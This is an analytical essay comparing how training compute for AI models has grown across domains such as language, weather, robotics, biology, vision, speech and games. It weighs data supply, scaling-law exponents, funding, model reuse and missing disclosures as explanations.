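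In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for biological sequence models had grown by a factor of 8.7 to 10.4 per year over about six years, depending on how many of the smallest models it excluded. It put the yearly factor at about 10 for language and 4 for vision, so vision was already falling behind. Biology's rate was high in large part because its early models were tiny.

The records have since moved much further apart. The next table starts in February 2022, when Sevilla and colleagues' data end, and uses Epoch AI's figures up to September 2025. The language row includes models that also handle pictures or speech, while the other rows include only models with a single domain label.

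| Domain | Record in February 2022 (FLOP) | Record in September 2025 (FLOP) | Increase | Last record set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | FLAN 137B, 2.0 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 250-fold | July 2025 |
| Weather | FourCastNet, 3.5 × 10²⁰ | Pangu-Weather, 4.0 × 10²² | 110-fold | July 2023 |
| Robotics | DD-PPO, 7.8 × 10²⁰ | RDT-1B, 4.1 × 10²² | 53-fold | October 2024 |
| Biology | ProtBERT-BFD, 3.9 × 10²² | ESM3, 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 28-fold | June 2024 |
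| Image generation | DALL-E, 4.7 × 10²² | Parti, 5.1 × 10²³ | 11-fold | June 2022 |
| Vision | ViT-G/14, 5.8 × 10²² | ViT-22B, 1.9 × 10²³ | 3-fold | February 2023 |
| Speech | ContextNet + Noisy Student, 8.2 × 10²¹ | The same | None | 2020 |
| Games | AlphaStar, 1.1 × 10²³ | The same | None | October 2019 |

Training compute for notable models has grown 4.4-fold per year over the long run. At that rate, a domain's record would have risen about 180-fold over these three and a half years. Only language exceeded that. Of the other domains, weather came closest, but its whole rise took place in 2022, when Huawei released Pangu-Weather as a preprint.

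Training compute may have grown at different rates because domains differ in how much data they have, how much their models improve with scale, who pays for training, and whether developers can adapt an existing model.

### The supply of data

Data supplies are hard to compare directly, because an hour of speech and a protein sequence have no common unit. But we can ask how large a training run each supply would support. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with D tokens would train a model with D ÷ 20 parameters. One pass through the data would then take:

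training compute = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Compute rises with the square of the data, so ten times more data supports a run 100 times larger.

| Data | Amount | Tokens | Supported compute (FLOP) | Record (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality public text | – | 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| All text on the indexed web | 500 trillion words | at least 5 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
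| Labelled pictures | 3 billion | 7.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Transcribed speech | 680,000 hours | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 8.2 × 10²¹ |
| Protein sequences | 7 billion | 1.4 × 10¹² | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Robot recordings | 500,000 hours | 2.8 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | about 10²³ |

The two text figures come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and Epoch AI. The pictures are the collection Google used for ViT-G/14, the speech is the collection OpenAI used for Whisper, and the robot recordings are Generalist's. The token counts assume 256 tokens per picture, 40 per second of speech, 200 per protein and six pictures per second of robot recording. The robotics record covers only robot training.

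In vision, speech and biology, the compute used in the largest training run is within a factor of three of what the data would support at 20 tokens per parameter. Some of this agreement is luck, because that ratio comes from text. Image generators do best with about 200 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the same pictures would support only a tenth as much compute. Still, the comparison makes it less surprising that speech models stopped near 10²² FLOP while text models passed 10²⁶.

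Weather doesn't fit into the table. The 58,000 snapshots in ERA5 contain about 5 × 10¹² numbers, half as many as there are tokens of high-quality text, but most of the numbers can be predicted from their neighbours.

Developers can also train on the same data repeatedly, but this seems to work less well for pictures and sound than for text. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained 268 models on text, images and audio. They described the value of r passes through a dataset, measured in passes through fresh data, as:

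value = 1 + R × (1 − e^(−(r − 1) ÷ R))

R is the most that repetition can add, as a multiple of the original dataset. It was 1.76 for audio and 1.00 for images, so five passes through a set of images were worth about as much as one pass through twice as many different images. Earlier work found that text loses little value over four passes, and Epoch AI estimates that repetition expands the effective supply of text two- to fivefold.

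Two passes may not be a firm limit. Khandelwal and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, which may overfit sooner than other models, and they still recommend 5.3 passes through the audio in their worked example of a very large training run. OpenVLA's developers trained it for 27 passes through their robot recordings, and it kept improving.

A shortage of data can hold a domain back, but plentiful data doesn't give developers a reason to use it. Speech recognition before 2020 is the best case for the data explanation, because networks trained only on transcribed audio got worse as they grew. Games are the clearest case against it, because they were the first domain to stop setting records even though self-play provides unlimited data. Video is also hard to explain this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that video could provide 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, at least 100 times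 the supply of high-quality text, although it notes that a single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph.

### The return on scale

If developers had simply followed the steepest improvement, language would have been an unlikely choice. In 2020, OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* compared several kinds of data using similar networks and fitted the loss with:

L = L∞ + (C₀ ÷ C)^α

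C is training compute, C₀ and α are fitted constants, and L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. With a larger α, the loss above the floor shrinks faster as compute grows. The last two columns show the effect of increasing compute from 1 to 10 petaflop/s-days, calculated from the published formulas.

| Data | α | Fall in loss above the floor (%) | Fall in total loss (%) |
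|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.048 | 10 | 10 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21 | 1 |
| Video | 0.14 | 28 | 5 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 32 | 17 |

Language had by far the smallest exponent, but the OpenAI team found no floor for its loss, so language models still had a lot of room to improve. Image models were already close to their floor, so even a large relative improvement hardly changed their total loss. Mathematics had a large exponent and plenty of room to improve, yet no developer is known to have used 10²⁴ FLOP on a specialised mathematics system before AlphaProof.

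A low loss floor is also only a partial explanation. The same OpenAI study found that fine-tuned image models kept getting better at classifying ImageNet pictures even when their pre-training loss had almost stopped falling. The last small reductions in loss may therefore account for much of a model's usefulness.

Khandelwal and colleagues' newer results show the same pattern. If model size and data grow in the best proportions, their fitted exponents imply that ten times more compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by 32% for text, 37% for audio and 44% for images. The differences are smaller than in 2020, but text still improves least.

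In 2019, Hestness and colleagues started from an accuracy target for each field and estimated the training time needed to reach it. On a single chip, one pass through the necessary data would take 84 days for image classification and 93 for speech recognition, but about 16,000 days for translation and 31,000 for a language model. The language model needed the most time because its error fell slowly as data increased.

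This ranking was right about which domains would use the most compute, but the image projection was too optimistic. Hestness and colleagues expected a 5% error rate on ImageNet from 103 million images and 732 million parameters. ViT-G/14 had more than twice as many parameters and was trained on far more images, but its error rate was still 9.55%, partly because some of the labels are wrong.

Slow improvement can increase the use of compute if someone wants the result badly enough, but it can't explain why training compute in robotics has stayed so small. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted a scaling law to robot world models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and chose the formula that best predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. Scaling evidently improves robotics models too, at least at predicting what will happen next.

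Studies often report another exponent, which describes how to divide extra compute between parameters and data, but it is no better at predicting which domains will grow. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best number of parameters rises with compute C as C^0.50 for both text and images, and *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found about the same for models of atoms. For audio, Khandelwal and colleagues found an exponent of 0.62, while an earlier study they cite found 0.37.

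Differences in method can matter as much as differences between domains. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists published values from 0.45 to 0.73 for web text alone. For DNA, values range from 0.39 to 0.55 depending on the type of network.

### Who pays for a larger model

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold per year, while their training compute grows fivefold. Compute is growing faster than cost because performance per dollar has risen by 49% per year since 2023. A developer who spent the same amount on a training run each year would therefore have about 3.3 times as much compute after three years. In domains where the training compute record has stayed flat, developers have probably been spending less on their largest runs.

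Most of these runs would be cheap to repeat today. At $2 per H100-hour and 33% utilisation, the approximate costs would be:

| Model | Cost of repeating the run |
|---|---|
| ContextNet + Noisy Student | $14,000 |
| Pangu-Weather | $68,000 |
| AlphaStar | $190,000 |
| ViT-22B | $320,000 |
| ESM3 | $1.9 million |
| Grok 4 | $850 million |

Google could easily afford to train a speech recogniser with 100 times as much compute as its 2020 record. Similarly, Epoch AI noted in 2024 that Meta and Google DeepMind regularly used 10 to 100 times more resources on other models than on protein models. Such companies limit the compute they use in a domain according to what they expect to gain from a larger model.

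Language models offer the largest gains because one model can serve customers in many industries. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers far more than training, but only a company with large revenue or very confident investors could sustain it. Advertising supports the same explanation, since Meta can measure how many more purchases a better recommender produces, and the training compute for its GEM model grew fourfold in a year.

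AlphaGo Zero doesn't fit a commercial explanation of compute growth well. Outsiders estimated that it cost $35 million, and DeepMind had no product to sell from it. Prestige and scientific curiosity were enough to justify one record-setting training run, though apparently not a long series of them.

Budgets limit how much compute universities can use for training. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) finds that about 7 billion parameters is the most common size among released scientific models, and lists scarce compute and memory among the reasons. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) also describes limited access to compute, along with the high cost of accurate data.

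Money and data are also hard to separate, because money can buy data. Generalist's robot recordings would have cost at least $10 million in wages, while training a model the size of OpenVLA on them once would cost about $200,000 at the same chip price. A company that expected robots to earn as much as chatbots could pay for many more recordings. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says nobody knows whether neural networks dominate because of something intrinsic or because they have received far more research effort, data, hardware and money than other methods. The same uncertainty could apply to language's dominance within AI.

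### Adapting a model that already exists

Once a capable general model is available, developers in other fields can often get good results by training it a little further. In robotics, for example, robot training made up only about 8% of OpenVLA's compute. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) notes that developers also routinely use CLIP-style image encoders as ready-made parts of larger systems. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes adding images and audio to an open text model by continuing its training, first on each kind of data and then on pairs with text.

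Scientists also mostly use models that others have built. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) found that in 2015, the average model scientists used was 5.4 times larger than the average new model. By 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average model scientists used. Reusing models therefore doesn't give every field the benefit of the largest ones.

Khandelwal and colleagues offer a possible reason why image recognition moved into language models so readily. They estimated how much training on one kind of data helps or hurts learning from another:

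effective data = actual data × e^(v × share)

Here, share is the other data's fraction of the training mixture, and v is positive if that data helps. For the effect of text on understanding images, v was +0.40, so in a mixture that is 90% text, the images would be worth about 43% more than on their own. For generating images, v was −0.72, which would cut their value roughly in half in the same mixture. This is consistent with specialised image generators remaining competitive, although OpenAI and Google have also built image generation into their general models.

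Audio loses the most when different kinds of data share a model. When each kind made up a tenth of the mixture, the model performed as though it had only 66% of its parameters for text, 47% for images and 19% for audio. A separate speech recogniser avoids this loss, which gives companies another reason to keep using small recognisers.

Reuse is a plausible explanation for vision, where ViT-22B set the last compute record one month before OpenAI announced GPT-4, which could read images. It does not explain why scaling stopped in games and speech. AlphaStar came out seven months before GPT-3, and speech compute stopped growing years before developers commonly built recognisers on large language models. Reuse may still explain why nobody resumed scaling in those two domains.

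Weather forecasting is the clearest exception. None of the seven weather models in Epoch AI's table builds on a language model, and no general model is an obvious substitute, yet the record for training compute stopped rising. Training compute in biology, where the leading models learn from sequences rather than text, kept growing at least until Evo 2.

### Real plateaus and missing figures

A domain's record for training compute may stay flat only because developers stopped publishing. Epoch AI's trend for notable models leaves out any model without a compute estimate. According to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, an estimate can start from the cost of a training run, the hardware or the model's design. If a company discloses too little for any method, its model can't set a record.

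The plateaus in training compute for separate vision and weather models were probably real, at least until mid-2025, because developers kept publishing detailed accounts of new models that fell short of the record. In vision, DINOv3 and Perception Encoder were both among the leading encoders of 2025. Both came with enough detail to estimate their training compute, and neither clearly exceeded that of ViT-22B. FGN provides similar evidence for weather. The halt in games is also probably real, because a company that trained a much larger game-playing system would have had little reason to hide it.

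Epoch AI considers missing data an unlikely cause of the slowdown in compute growth for protein models after 2021. Its data covers a small share of these models, especially before 2020, but models that use a lot of compute tend to attract attention. This argument is persuasive for models from academic and non-profit groups, but weaker for those from drug companies, which can profit from a model without announcing it.

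The trend in speech is harder to judge. iFlytek's encoder took about as much compute to train as the largest speech recognisers of 2020 and 2022, which suggests a real plateau. But Alibaba appears to have used ten times more audio and has not published a compute figure.

The leading companies in recommendation, self-driving, and image and video generation disclose too little for public data to establish that training compute has plateaued in those domains. The only recommender in Epoch AI's table took 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. Meta's GEM uses almost 50,000 times that amount in a day, according to the rough estimate from Meta's hardware.
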